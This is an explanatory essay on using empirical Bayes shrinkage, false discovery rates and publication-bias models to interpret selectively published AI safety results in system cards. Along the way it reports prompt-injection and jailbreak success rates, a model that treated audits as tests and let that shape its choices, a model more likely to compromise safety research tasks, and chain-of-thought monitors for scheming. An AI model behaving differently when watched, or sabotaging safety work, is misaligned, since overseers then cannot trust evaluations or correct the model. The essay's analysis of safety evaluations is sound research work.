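# Empirical Bayes and false discovery rates for selectively published AI safety results

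## Published safety rates and the results that may be missing

Empirical Bayes methods, false discovery rate control and models of publication bias are statistical tools for interpreting many noisy results together. Empirical Bayes methods use the whole collection of results to improve each estimate. False discovery rate control limits the share of declared findings that are false. Models of publication bias describe how a result affects its own chance of being published, and then try to correct for that effect. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used such tools for decades because their journals tended to publish striking results while dull ones went unpublished.

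The same worry arises about AI safety results. A company that releases a large AI model usually publishes a system card, which is a public report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Two kinds of number in these cards matter most here. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to get forbidden output from a model that a judge, often another AI model, counts as successful. A dangerous-capability score is a model's result on a test of skills that could help cause serious harm, such as virology troubleshooting or hacking. The developer runs most of the tests and decides what goes into the card, so outsiders cannot tell which other evaluations were run.

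Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, includes a test of prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against Fable 5.1, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and in 2.05% with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on.

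The 9.26% contains chance error even if the card reports every test of this kind. If other tests were run but left off the card, what a reader can infer from the figure also depends on those missing results.

### The chance error in a rate

Forty scenarios with 200 attempts each make 8,000 attempts, so a success rate of 9.26% means about 741 successes. The true quantity that a published number is meant to estimate is called its estimand, which here is the attacker's long-run success rate. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For a rate p from n independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.0926 × 0.9074 / 8,000), or about 0.0032, a third of a percentage point. An estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so if the attempts are independent, the true rate is probably between 8.6% and 9.9%.

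That range is too narrow for most purposes. The formula treats the attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance, the probability of 200 failures in a row in a given scenario would be less than one in a hundred million. Yet Anthropic reports at least one success in only 31 of the 40 scenarios. All 200 attempts failed in the other nine, so some scenarios are plainly much harder to attack than others.

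The narrow range is adequate for a reader who cares only about those 40 scenarios. Most readers want to know about coding work in general, and for that purpose the 40 scenarios are a small sample. The usual adjustment multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. Anthropic does not publish ρ. If we assume it is 0.1, the factor is 20.9, the standard error grows to about 1.5 points, and the range becomes roughly 6% to 12%.

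Rates from small samples are less precise. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Its system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model. That is 81%, with a standard error of about ten points.

When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. An attack with a true success rate of 1.5% would still have no successes in 200 attempts about one time in twenty. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing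 it, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

In an invented example, long testing has established that 10% of attacks succeed against an older model, and 28 of 400 attacks (7%) succeed against a new one. To judge whether the new model's true rate differs from the reference value of 10%, analysts start with the null hypothesis that it is also 10%. If so, the standard error of the new rate is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015. The z-score is the estimate's distance from the reference value divided by its standard error: (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.015 = −2. The p-value is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least this far from the reference value in either direction. For a z-score of −2, it is about 0.046. Researchers by convention call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is narrowly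 significant.

This calculation treats the test as the only one run. Suppose instead that the developer ran 20 such tests, each with a true rate of 10%, and reported only the lowest observed rate in the card. The chance that at least one test would show a rate of 7% or lower is close to 40%. A reader who saw only that test would still compute a p-value of 0.046 and would have no way of knowing that the selection had made it misleading.

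Some cards do report significance. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an asterisk marks a significant change from the previous model. The card uses McNemar's test, which compares both models on the same prompts and counts only those on which one model passed and the other failed. The share of acceptable responses to requests for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, and this change has an asterisk. The share for hateful content fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but has no asterisk. This can happen because a smaller change can be significant if there are more prompts. OpenAI describes the categories without an asterisk as "comparable" to the previous model. That is a stronger claim than the test supports, because a missing asterisk may only mean that there were too few prompts to detect a change.

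### Four kinds of omission

A developer may leave out a whole evaluation because it disliked the result or decided that the test was no longer informative. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, from the Fable 5.1 card because of saturation (scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart). It also stopped reporting some older models' results on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, because competitors in public contests had tailored attacks to those models, which made the comparison unfair. Anthropic announced both changes and gave its reasons, so readers can take them into account, which they can't do when an omission is unannounced.

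A developer may also run an evaluation several times, or on several variants of a model, and report one result. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a practice of this sort. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at various points in training, including "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Many of the dangerous-capability results in the card come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Anthropic calls this approach conservative, which it is for ruling out a danger, but the highest score will tend to overestimate what the released model can do. This would be true even if all the snapshots were equally able, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually due partly to luck.

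A published rate also has no definite meaning without certain details, above all the number of attempts and the test conditions. VentureBeat took its attack success rates for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. (If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would reach about 95% after 15 attempts, so again some scenarios must be far harder than others.) In the coding environment, the rate was 0%.

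The Fable 5.1 results vary just as widely. The 9.26% is the share of attempts that succeeded. In the same data, the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, or 77.5%. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark of ready-made attacks, the success rate was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The conditions had also changed since earlier cards. When one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biology content blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in place of Fable 5.1, and the published rates include those answers. Anthropic explains all this. If it had published only one of these numbers as the "attack success rate", readers would have learned very little, even though the number was accurate.

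OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 Instant also omits the number of prompts. Its scores for extremist content across four successive models are 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943. These would fit 53 prompts with zero, one, zero and three failures, or 106 prompts with twice as many failures, so a reader has to guess the sample size to calculate a standard error.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% or less for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card contains little or nothing on how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If so, a reader who distrusts the published misbehaviour rates does not know whether to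 adjust them up or down.

Finally, a company can release a model without a card, leaving out every result for that model. Outsiders can count the models that lack cards because the releases are public, but they can't count the evaluations that a company ran and did not publish. Missing cards may still bias the published safety rates. If the companies that skip cards are the ones that test least or are least satisfied with their results, the models with cards are an unusually well-behaved set.

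### The direction of selection

Medical trials that find a large effect get published more easily than trials that find none, so published effects are too large on average and a correction pulls them towards zero. The same correction will often move attack success rates in the wrong direction.

Researchers who present a new jailbreak, meaning a method of getting past a model's safeguards, benefit from a high success rate. If they tried several target models and judges and reported the best combination, their rate is probably too high and a correction should lower it. A developer defending a release benefits from a low rate. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing indicates that OpenAI chose this set from several because it was the most flattering. If it had, the share of requests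 that get through would probably be higher than the implied 8.5%, and a correction should raise the figure. Pulling it towards zero would make the underestimate worse.

Capability scores are harder to classify, because a high score can support a developer's case for strict safeguards or restricted access while also advertising the product. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as highly capable in cybersecurity based on tests at a very high reasoning setting, although the deployed model runs at a low one. Such a score overstates the capability users get, but it may still understate what the model could do. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because better elicitation (the prompting, tools, attempts and other effort used to bring out what a model can do) might produce higher scores.

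Developers also have a reason to want low capability scores, since crossing a threshold in their own safety policies can oblige them to add protections. That incentive could have affected one result in the Fable 5.1 card. A helpful-only variant of the model ran simulated influence campaigns on social media and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive, on the grounds that the test was saturated and its targets were simulated people. That judgement is open to doubt, but Anthropic did publish the scores.

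How developers build their tests can also raise a rate. OpenAI made the GPT-5.5 Instant safety prompts from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For a jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed every example on which all its models were consistently safe. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks for its benchmark because they worked across many target models. These choices make a model look worse than it would on an unfiltered set. A developer that wants a low rate may therefore publish one from a test designed to produce a high rate, so the published rate could be biased in either direction.

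Developers do publish some unwelcome numbers. The 9.26% is unflattering, since the same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 2.68% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.3%, both with thinking on and the detectors off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's November 2026 card reports regressions in jailbreak resistance, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse. These examples are evidence against the simplest form of selection, in which developers publish only good results, but they are compatible with a milder form in which developers publish moderately bad results and withhold the worst.

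Speaking of "deflating" a published rate therefore assumes that the rate is too high, which nobody has established. Shrinkage, the adjustment at the centre of empirical Bayes, moves a noisy estimate towards the values typical of its collection, so it raises some rates and lowers others. Correcting for missing results also requires an account of which results tended to go missing. Each method supplies that account through its assumptions, so its usefulness for AI safety depends on what it assumes about the results outsiders cannot see and whether system cards satisfy that assumption.

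## What is known about omissions from system cards

Outsiders cannot see which evaluations a developer ran, so researchers have studied omissions by deciding what a good system card would contain and checking which parts are absent. They have found many gaps but have learned much less about whether the missing results are worse than the published ones.

### Details missing from published tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions with scored answers) of chemical and biological skills. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how the developer tried to draw out the model's full abilities, the model's scores, the baseline (usually human experts) and the developer's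 interpretation. A card should state, for example, how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, and how uncertain the score is.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied this checklist to three cards from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each test, they marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit required everything that STREAM lists as a minimum, and full credit also required all or most of a longer list. A detail withheld for security reasons could still count if an independent party had vouched for it. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, all three settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Only one of them did the initial scoring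 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some criteria are alternatives, since a test graded by people calls for different details from one graded by a model. The overall tally has 23 items, and for 16 of them at least one card gave at least the minimum detail for at least one test. This tally overstates how well individual cards did because it takes the best score on each criterion from any test in any card. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-reported test in the Claude 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

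No card met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

- No card gave an example question. Anthropic's Claude 4 card includes a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, and without a sample question a reader can't tell whether it tests recall of facts or the ability to plan.
- No card fully described the elicitation, so a low score could reflect a weak model or weak prompting.
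- No card stated concretely what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

One omission clearly made a card more reassuring. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. These results do not show that Google left out expert scores to make the card more reassuring.

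Later cards filled some of the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives expert baselines for its biology results and explains how OpenAI calculated its 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI warns that these intervals can be too narrow because they ignore differences in difficulty between problems. The standard error for Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios was too small for the same reason. For a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI gives the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. But OpenAI classified GPT-5 as highly capable in biology as a precaution, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence", so it is unclear which scores would have led to a lower classification. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a later Anthropic card with details of the elicitation setup, human baselines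 and thresholds for ruling a danger in or out.

Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. For their audit, they chose three of the most detailed cards available. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or too little about biology to assess, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than the audit suggests.

The larger limitation here is that STREAM grades only the reporting of tests that appear in a card. None of its criteria requires a list of every test the developer ran. A developer could satisfy all of them for each published benchmark and still leave out the benchmark with the most alarming result. McCaslin and colleagues mention selective testing and disclosure as a separate concern, including publishing results only from models with safeguards switched on and privately testing several model variants.

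### Topics missing from release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of whether developers report on certain subjects at all. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

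The developers' reports averaged 0.72 and the outside evaluations 2.62. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers found their sources. They collected release reports whether or not these dealt with a topic, and a report that ignored bias scored zero for it. They found outside studies largely by searching for evaluations of each topic and keeping the peer-reviewed ones, so a study found this way could hardly score zero on its topic. The developers' low average is more informative than the comparison, because it means that their typical treatment of a topic fell short of a vague mention.

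Reporting also declined over time, though unevenly. Meta scored 3 for reporting on bias in its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but 1 for Llama 4 in April 2025. Google's score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 3 for a model released in December 2021 to 0 for Gemini 2.5, while Meta still scored 3 in that category for Llama 4.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed people at companies and non-profits that develop models to find out why some topics go unreported. Some gaps seemed to come from the difficulty of evaluation. Interviewees said that most of the topics had few good evaluation methods and that new ones take a great deal of time to design. Difficulty seemed less likely to explain the gaps on environmental impact, because developers had reported it before and then stopped. One interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything."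 Another said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

This is the most direct evidence of self-serving omission, but it concerns subjects that have little to do with jailbreaks or weapons. The researchers excluded joint evaluations with outside testers from their scores because these mostly covered other areas, such as biosecurity. Of the seven topics, sensitive content is the closest to an attack success rate, and it was also the topic that developers and outsiders reported most consistently. Companies may therefore be more forthcoming about jailbreaks than about carbon emissions, but they may also have more to lose from a bad jailbreak result.

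The amount of safety information in a model's card seems to depend more on who made the model than on how many people use it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. The researchers measured each card's depth by counting keywords related to safety and governance. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in depth, while cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another. Counting keywords is a crude method, since a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can add to the count without reporting a test result. Still, the pattern suggests that many omissions come from a developer's general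 habits, and those omissions would not depend on how well a particular model did in testing.

### The GPT-5.4 Pro case

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive version for difficult tasks. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI published some of Pro's scores on capability benchmarks, but critics could find no public safety evaluations of it.

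The critics had noticed the gap when they ran a biology benchmark on the previous Pro model by mistake, saw unexpectedly high scores and found no published figures to check them against. They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro itself posed a catastrophic risk, but they objected that people tracking the dangers of AI would be relying on scores from a weaker system. They later acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, an earlier model, and that Pro was probably the same underlying model with more computation.

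OpenAI had given its reason in the GPT-5 card seven months earlier. GPT-5 Pro used "parallel test time compute", which means roughly that the model makes several attempts at a problem at once and the system combines them or picks the best. OpenAI did not rerun the safety tests on Pro because it judged the ordinary version's results to be "strong proxies". The argument for this is that a model that is safe however people use it should also be safe when OpenAI runs it several times. Critics could object that users get the whole system, and extra attempts can change what it can do. OpenAI partly accepted this objection in the same card and ran its biology evaluations on Pro, reasoning that more computation can raise scores and that the model was already near a danger threshold.

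The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), set out a more explicit policy. OpenAI says it generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

The GPT-5.4 card has results for one estimand, the performance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and none for another, the performance of GPT-5.4 Pro. Pro uses more computation, which usually helps, so the published capability scores probably understate what it can do. The direction of the difference is unclear for jailbreaks, because extra reasoning could make a model better at spotting an attack or at carrying out the harmful request. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so a somewhat higher score for Pro might not have changed its precautions.

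Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately or not at all. A company can't suppress a result it never obtained, although it can avoid a test because it expects to dislike the result. The same uncertainty applies to outside testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September, so there may have been no result to publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews, so there may be results that outsiders can't see.

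### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Omissions would matter less if outsiders could rerun a developer's tests and produce the missing numbers themselves. The Norwegian research centre Simula examined whether they could in a review of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

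Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others need model settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public, or very large amounts of computation. Small differences in settings can matter. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Simula found similar obstacles across the industry and judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about comparisons between models and about contamination (a model having seen test material during training).

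The review also criticises how the card presents bad news. Testing by the UK's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and resistance to prompt injection had also declined. Anthropic included these findings in the card, but Simula says they get little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Someone who collects every number in the card would still find them, even though a reader of only the summary would not, so this is a failure of emphasis and needs no statistical correction.

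A result that nobody can reproduce may be accurate, but readers can't check it against a second measurement. A second measurement is sometimes available when an outside organisation owns the test. For example, a virology benchmark's designers found an improvement in o3 on their own test that OpenAI's easier format had not shown.

A developer may influence what outside evaluators publish, even when it gives them access. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays an account from two people familiar with negotiations over evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that, until at least October 5, 2026, both companies wanted strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before decide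 what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details, does not want to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large.

### Innocent and self-serving reasons

Developers have several legitimate reasons to leave results or test details out of a system card. If a model saw a test during training, its score may be a poor guide to how it would do on new material. Publishing the exact questions from a bioweapons test could help an attacker. A benchmark may also be saturated, as CyberGym was. An omission is self-serving if a developer leaves out a result because it would embarrass the company or oblige it to add safeguards.

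Saturation is the easiest of these reasons to check, because earlier cards usually contain the near-perfect scores. OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 card that it would retire its standard test of requests for forbidden content because of saturation. GPT-5's thinking model gave safe responses to 99.5% to 99.9% of prompts on a jailbreak test based on the public StrongReject benchmark, and OpenAI had replaced that test with a harder one by GPT-5.4. Both decisions look reasonable from the published scores.

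Contamination is harder to verify because outsiders rarely have the training data. OpenAI published prompt injection results for GPT-5.4 even though the test came from the same data as the model's training. It warned that the results do not show how the model handles new attacks. According to Simula, Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

Without independent confirmation, readers also can't tell whether a security redaction hides a detail that would help an attacker or one that would embarrass the company. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the card. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can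 overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

An omission can be hard to classify even when the developer explains it fully, as one decision in the GPT-5.4 card shows. OpenAI tests whether a second AI model, called a monitor, can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that the first model writes before it answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of these tests, called Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI's staff reviewed the errors and concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatches between what the monitor flagged and what the grader counted as misbehaviour. The company will leave both groups out of future cards until it has fixed them.

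That explanation may well be correct, but OpenAI looked for faults in the grading after seeing bad results, and it describes no similar review of the "Impossible tasks" group, where the model improved. Faulty grading can make a model look better as easily as worse. A developer that investigates only its disappointing scores will mostly remove the faults that made its model look worse, so the remaining scores will be too favourable on average, even if everyone involved is honest.

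For a correction, the motive for an omission matters less than whether the omission depended on the result. Retiring saturated tests is innocent, but it depends on the result by definition. Its effect differs between attack success rates and dangerous-capability scores. When a developer retires a jailbreak test on which attacks almost never succeed, the average success rate in the card rises, and the model looks less safe than it would with the old test included. When Anthropic dropped CyberGym, it removed a very high dangerous-capability score, which makes the card look less alarming.

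### What a count of omissions leaves open

Reed and colleagues counted missing reporting details, Reuel and colleagues counted missing topics, and Chae and colleagues counted missing features of cards. None of them had a count of the evaluations that developers ran or could compare published results with unpublished ones. Correcting for selective publication requires the publication probability, which is the chance that a result is published as a function of what the result was, and even a perfect count of omissions would not supply it.

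The right correction for missing results depends on why they were left out, not only on how many are missing. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally large jailbreak tests and publishes ten of them, with an average attack success rate of 5%. If it left out the other ten for lack of space, the average across all 20 is probably also close to 5%, so no correction is needed. If it left out the ten highest rates, and those averaged 15%, the overall average is 10%, double the published figure. If it left out ten saturated tests on which no attack succeeded, the overall average is 2.5%, half the published figure.

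Discontinued tests provide partial evidence of how omission depends on results. When a benchmark appears in one system card but not the next, outsiders can see its score from before the developer dropped it. Such scores are available for CyberGym and OpenAI's two monitoring tests, but a test may never have appeared in any card if the developer disliked its first result.

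## Shrinkage when every result is reported

Even when a developer publishes every evaluation it ran, with the number of attempts in each, the highest and lowest reported rates tend to be more extreme than the true rates, because they are partly due to luck. Empirical Bayes corrects for this by using all the results to adjust each one. The methods for incomplete sets of results build on this simpler case.

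The adjustment is necessary even if nobody made a mistake. An unbiased test gives results that average to the true rate over many repetitions, but it doesn't follow that tests with a result of 16% have true rates that average 16%. The statistician Stephen Senn (2008) likens this inference to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European. If most true rates in a collection are near 5%, many more tests have a true rate of 12% than 20%, so a result of 16% is more often an overestimate than an underestimate.

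### Learning the prior from the results

In the simplest model, a test has an unknown true rate μ, and its published estimate X is normally distributed around μ with variance s², where s is the standard error. The prior is the distribution of true rates across the collection of tests. Suppose it is also normal, with mean m and variance t². A large t² means that the true rates vary widely between tests.

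Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible μ by the probability of getting X if that μ were the true rate. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third, called the posterior distribution, which describes what an analyst knows about μ after seeing X. Its mean is an average of m and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

posterior mean = (m/t² + X/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²) = m + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (X − m)

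Shrinkage multiplies each result's distance from m by t²/(t² + s²). A precise result has a small s², so it hardly moves. A noisy result from a collection of similar tests moves most of the way to m.

In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates m and t² from the collection of results, whereas many Bayesian analysts choose them from outside knowledge. The average of the results estimates m. Both real differences and chance spread the results out, so their variance estimates t² + s², and subtracting s² gives an estimate of t². If that estimate is negative, chance alone could explain the spread, and the analyst sets t² to zero.

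For example, suppose ten jailbreak tests give attack success rates of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 17%, each with a standard error of three points. The average is 9% and the variance is 23.1. Subtracting s² = 9 leaves t² = 14.1, so each result keeps 14.1/23.1, or 61%, of its distance from the average. The 17% becomes 13.9% and the 2% becomes 4.7%.

This calculation assumed a bell-shaped prior, but the statistician Charles Stein found in the 1950s that shrinkage helps even without a prior. When someone estimates three or more true values at once from normally distributed results, some rule has a lower total squared error on average than the raw results, whatever the true values are. Stein and Willard James published such a rule in 1961. One version shrinks N results towards their own average and requires N to be at least four. Each result keeps 1 − (N − 3)s²/S of its distance from that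 average, where S is the sum of the squared distances. In the example, S is 208, so each result keeps 70% of its distance and the 17% becomes 14.6%.

The James-Stein result is a guarantee about the total error over the collection. The estimate for any particular test can get worse.

### A case with rates

The normal model is only approximate for rates. It allows rates below zero, and it treats the standard error as known, although that error depends on the rate. A beta distribution avoids both problems. It covers only values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Beta(2, 38) has a mean of 2/40, or 5%, and carries as much weight as 40 earlier attempts of which two succeeded.

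With this prior, a test category with k successes in n attempts has the posterior distribution Beta(2 + k, 38 + n − k), with a mean of (2 + k)/(40 + n). Suppose a developer makes 50 attempts in each of many categories of forbidden request. A category with 8 successes has a raw rate of 16% and a posterior mean of 10/90, or 11.1%. A category with no successes has a raw rate of zero and a posterior mean of 2/90, or 2.2%.

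Shrinkage therefore raises observed rates of zero as well as lowering the highest ones. Under this prior, no category has a true rate of exactly zero, but about 19% of categories would show no successes in 50 attempts. The true rates of those categories would average 2.2%.

More data weakens the prior's influence. A category with 80 successes in 500 attempts also has a raw rate of 16%, but its posterior mean is 82/540, or 15.2%.

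An analyst can again estimate the prior parameters from the results. With Beta(2, 38), the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points and chance variation in 50 attempts has one of about 3.0, which combine to give about 4.6 for the observed rates. The analyst could work backwards to the prior from that spread and the average of 5%. Shrinkage leaves each result at 3.4²/4.6², or about 56%, of its original distance from the average, which matches the 50/90 from the beta formula.

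### Priors of any shape

The Columbia University statistician Herbert Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), set up the problem without fixing the shape of the prior. He also reported a remarkable shortcut, which he credited to Maurice Tweedie. Hayashi (2025), in *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling*, notes that a version of it had appeared in 1926. For normal errors, Tweedie's formula is

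posterior mean = X + s² × (slope of log f at X)

Here f is the curve describing how common each result is across the whole collection. The formula lowers the estimate where larger results are rarer, because log f slopes downwards there, and raises it where larger results are more common.

The proof starts with f(X), which is the average, over the prior, of the heights at X of the bell curves centred on each possible μ. The slope of each curve at X is its height times (μ − X)/s². Averaging these slopes gives the slope of f, and dividing by f gives the slope of log f, which therefore equals (posterior mean − X)/s². If f is a bell curve with mean m and variance t² + s², the slope of log f is −(X − m)/(t² + s²), and substituting this gives the earlier shrinkage formula.

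The formula no longer contains the prior, and analysts can estimate f from a histogram of the results. A genetics article, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, describes using the formula to adjust estimates of genetic variants' effects on a trait without knowing the distribution of true effects.

The shape of the prior can greatly change the estimates for extreme results. Suppose the true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the standard error is also 1. Tweedie's formula turns a result of 5 into about 4.0, while a normal prior with the same mean and variance would turn it into 3.0. The normal estimate is lower because a true value of 5 is nearly impossible under that prior but only rare under the exponential one. If the results measured a danger, using the normal prior would underestimate it by a quarter.

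In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, Bradley Efron (2011) used the formula to correct the largest few results in a big collection, which tend to be overestimates. The lecture notes *Selective Inference*, by García Rasines, describe Efron's simulation with the exponential prior; it corrected the 20 largest and 20 smallest of 1,000 results in each of 100 runs. According to Hayashi, the method performed well in simulations with this prior, but Efron warned that it was not very accurate for extremes such as the 99.9th percentile. A system card usually has dozens of comparable results at most, too few to trace f in any detail, so an analyst would have to assume a simple shape for it.

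### Picking out the worst result

A journalist who reads a card with 100 categories and writes about the worst one has chosen it because of its result. A standard significance test would need an adjustment for that choice. But in 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out, in a passage that García Rasines quotes, that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required".

With the Beta(2, 38) prior, the estimate for a category with 8 successes in 50 attempts is 11.1%, whether the journalist chose the category in advance or because it was the worst of 100. This is because 11.1% is the average true rate of all categories with 8 successes in 50, including those that reached 8 by luck. If the prior is known, learning that the other 99 categories had fewer successes doesn't change the estimate for this one.

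Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with a simulation. Each of 1,000 runs drew ten true values from a normal prior with variance 1 and generated one noisy result for each, with error variance 4. The shrinkage formula therefore estimates a true value by keeping 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the result's distance from the prior mean. Senn picked one of the ten pairs at random in half of the runs and the pair with the largest result in the other half. The slope relating true values to results was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the largest. The largest results were higher than the random picks, but a result of a given size predicted about the same true value in both groups.

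Dawid did not think this justified ignoring selection. In a remark published alongside Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, he said that when someone chooses what to estimate after seeing the data, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated". For example, a very wide prior, which many analysts choose in order to seem neutral, has a huge t² and produces almost no shrinkage. Using such a prior means assuming that true rates of 80% are as common as true rates of 5%. The worst of 100 categories would then keep its raw rate of 16%, and the analysis would repeat the error the journalist wanted to avoid.

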